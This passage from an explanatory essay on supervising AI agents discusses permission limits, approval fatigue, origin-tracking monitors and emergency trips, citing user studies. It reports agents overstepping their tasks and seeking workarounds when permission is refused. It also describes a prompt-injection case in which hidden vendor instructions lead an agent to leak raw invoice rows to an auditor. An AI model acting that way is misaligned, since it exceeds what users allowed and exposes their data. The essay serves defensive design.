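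Agents can also misjudge how much an instruction covers. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the folders they had permission to use but still did more than the task required. Agents also look for another way to proceed when a user refuses permission, whereas a helicopter's fast actuator stops when it reaches its limit.

Even people disagree about how far a request extends. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands and travel. Yan classified seven of the assistant's 18 actions as going beyond the assigned task. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which participants approved in 98 of the 109 cases where the assistant asked. Many participants may have regarded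 the call as part of the job.

If the accounts company tells its agent to "pay invoices that match an order, up to €500 each and €2,000 a day, only to accounts on file", software can enforce those limits however the agent interprets the instruction. The limits do not cover everything the company meant, such as not paying for goods that arrived broken.

### What people can do at speed

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control from oversight, which policy documents often confuse. Control acts before or during an operation and aims to prevent failure. Oversight sets policy or reviews what happened, and mostly detects, repairs or discourages failures. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to watch, so engineers define its limits beforehand and a program enforces them. Banks use oversight to catch some fraud after it has happened and reverse the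 transaction.

Control needs either complete limits written in advance or a person who judges each case in real time. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can supply either one for many AI systems. Complete limits are hard to write for general-purpose agents, and the agents' speed leaves people little time to judge. Manheim and Homewood consider real-time oversight of an AI model's changes to complex code meaningless, because even the developers often don't understand what a change will do. They don't conclude that supervision always fails, but they want a company to argue, for each risk, that its method is sufficient, which the presence of a human in the loop doesn't prove by itself.

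They suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure of supervision. If the accounts company reviews 90% of payments, spots 80% of the wrong ones it reviews and recovers half of that money, it saves 36% of what it would otherwise lose. Better detection alone can raise this to at most 45%.

Their warning about speed concerns whether a person can react before the harm occurs, which can be long after the action. The accounts agent changes bank details in 0.2 seconds, but the harm begins with the next payment, perhaps weeks later. A person has time to check the change if the company holds payments to the new account until the check is done. At PocketOS, the deletion itself was the harm, so there was no time to intervene after it.

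### Small permitted steps that add up

Sorting each action by its own consequences can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, had a limit on the size of each movement but none on the number of movements. The accounts agent could also cause harm through a combination, such as a hundred payments of €200. A cap on the daily total solves that, but information is harder to count than money.

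*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

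Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
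| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more information produced most of the improvement, about half of it from the exact details of the call and half from the instruction and the log. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the full log could be chance. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden actions, in a test where half the requests were bad. Real reviewers rarely see a bad request, so they have less reason to look closely.

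Behind the last version is a monitor that records where each file came from. If an agent makes a new file $z'$ from the files $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the new file inherits all their origins:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i).$$

The rule is deliberately crude in assuming that anything the agent read may have ended up in the result. When the monitor could also block actions, the number of attack runs with a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The monitor works less well without a complete record. With part of the record missing, it detected 51 of 80 combined violations instead of 69.

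The objection is sound, but layered control can answer it with limits on totals and a record of origins that the agent cannot edit. Long chains of steps remain a weakness. When a violation depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions whether they saw the consequence spelled out or only the plain log.

### Who sorts the actions

Somebody has to decide which class an action belongs to, and Waghmare and Sufi often disagreed with the toolmakers' choices. Yan tested an AI model that reads a tool's name, description and inputs and labels the tool by its consequences, such as spending or deleting. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, its main label matched the human annotators' for 90%, but its full set of labels matched for only 69%. The test was weighted towards ambiguous and high-stakes tools.

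When the classifier sorted ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels from one run to the next. Ten clear tools each got the same labels every time. If a user had forbidden a whole category, the classifier would have let through 14% of the tools that belonged in it. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the classifier made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

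Engineers also misclassify hazards, as Boeing did with MCAS. Speed is easier to measure, but sorting by speed put five of the six actions in the accounts example in the wrong layer. Classifying hazards is also a much smaller job for one company than for a classifier that has to handle any tool. The accounts company can sort its six actions by hand in an afternoon and send any new action to a person until it has sorted that one.

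*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that coarse classes block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. The classes should at least take amounts into account, because the same tool can pay €200 or €200,000. Yan's classifier gives every call to a tool the same label, whereas *CASEL* adjusts its estimate of harm for the amount and the number of records involved.

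### Approval without attention

Even if only serious actions reach a person, that person may approve them by habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's commands and handles most approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but that figure alone does not show carelessness, since most commands are probably safe.

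A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. According to Hyrax, a website that reported on the change, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product that the comparison favours, but the decline within a session fits what other researchers have found.

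The previous section estimated that a 30-second approval is worthwhile above about €670 of harm, assuming that people spot half of the mistakes. If they spot 13.6%, the threshold rises to about €2,450, and at 5% it is about €6,700. Adding a person who spots 13.6% of mistakes to the classifier also helps little. If the person's misses are independent of the classifier's, the two together miss 9.5% of dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the classifier alone.

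*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents may also have improved over that time. Reviews took longer to arrive, which suggests that reviewers weren't rushing, though a growing backlog could also explain the delay. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

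Yan's experiment suggests that asking for approval less often is not enough. One group was asked to approve every action, another only those that an AI model had flagged, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

| Group | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model flagged actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
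| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people with rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. When an overreaching action came back, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. They received fewer requests but did not answer them more carefully, perhaps because they felt protected by their own rules. The experiment has weaknesses, since Yan recruited part of the third group later without random assignment, and the assistant's mistakes had no real consequences for anyone.

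People do seem to read some of what they are asked to approve. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, and a plan covers the goal and how to reach it rather than a single action. The company's rule for bank details also requires the employee to phone the supplier, not just click. For most other commands, the evidence favours a limit or an automatic check over a tired reviewer.

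### Urgent and irreversible actions

*Parallax* (2026) proposes that an agent's software save enough of the earlier state to undo any destructive action within the systems it controls. The software may not be able to undo emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services, so the paper proposes that a person approve them first. Approval works unless the action is urgent and nobody is available to approve it.

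An agent that monitors an online shop at night might see an intruder copying customer records. Disconnecting the server would stop the copying, but the shop would lose sales that it can't get back. If the agent waits for an employee to wake up, the intruder could copy all the records. The nearest engineering model is the protective trip, in which people decide the condition, the action and the end state before the emergency. The shop's owner can let software disconnect only this server, and only when it detects a particular pattern of copying. The agent then needs no general permission to act in emergencies.

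The accounts company can also use a trip, a separate program that holds any payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed in the past seven days and alerts an employee. The program reads the bank's records, not the agent's description of what it did. If a late payment costs €40 in fees and a fraudulent one costs €30,000, holding the payment is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 750 is real.

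An automatic shutdown needs a safe state to end in. An agent has one if the situation stays tolerable until a person arrives. In office work, doing nothing is often safe, because an unpaid invoice or an unsent draft can usually wait until Monday. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions if something fails. This assumes that somebody is there to notice, but there may be nobody in a car delivering parcels, and a driverless car carrying only children has no adult who can take over.

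Some tasks have no safe state partway through. An agent that stops while moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in neither database. Its operator can create a safe state by having the agent copy everything, check the copy and only then switch over, so the old database still works if the agent stops before the switch. An agent that trades with borrowed money is harder to make safe, because an open position can keep losing value after the agent stops. The owner has to either decide in advance whether the software should sell, and at what loss, or stay available while the agent trades.

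Many trips at once can also cause harm, as they did on the Spanish grid. If thousands of companies used the same AI model to detect fraud, the same false alarm could delay all their payments to the same suppliers, and a small supplier might run out of cash. A company can calculate the late fee for its own payment, but it can't calculate how many others will stop paying on the same day.
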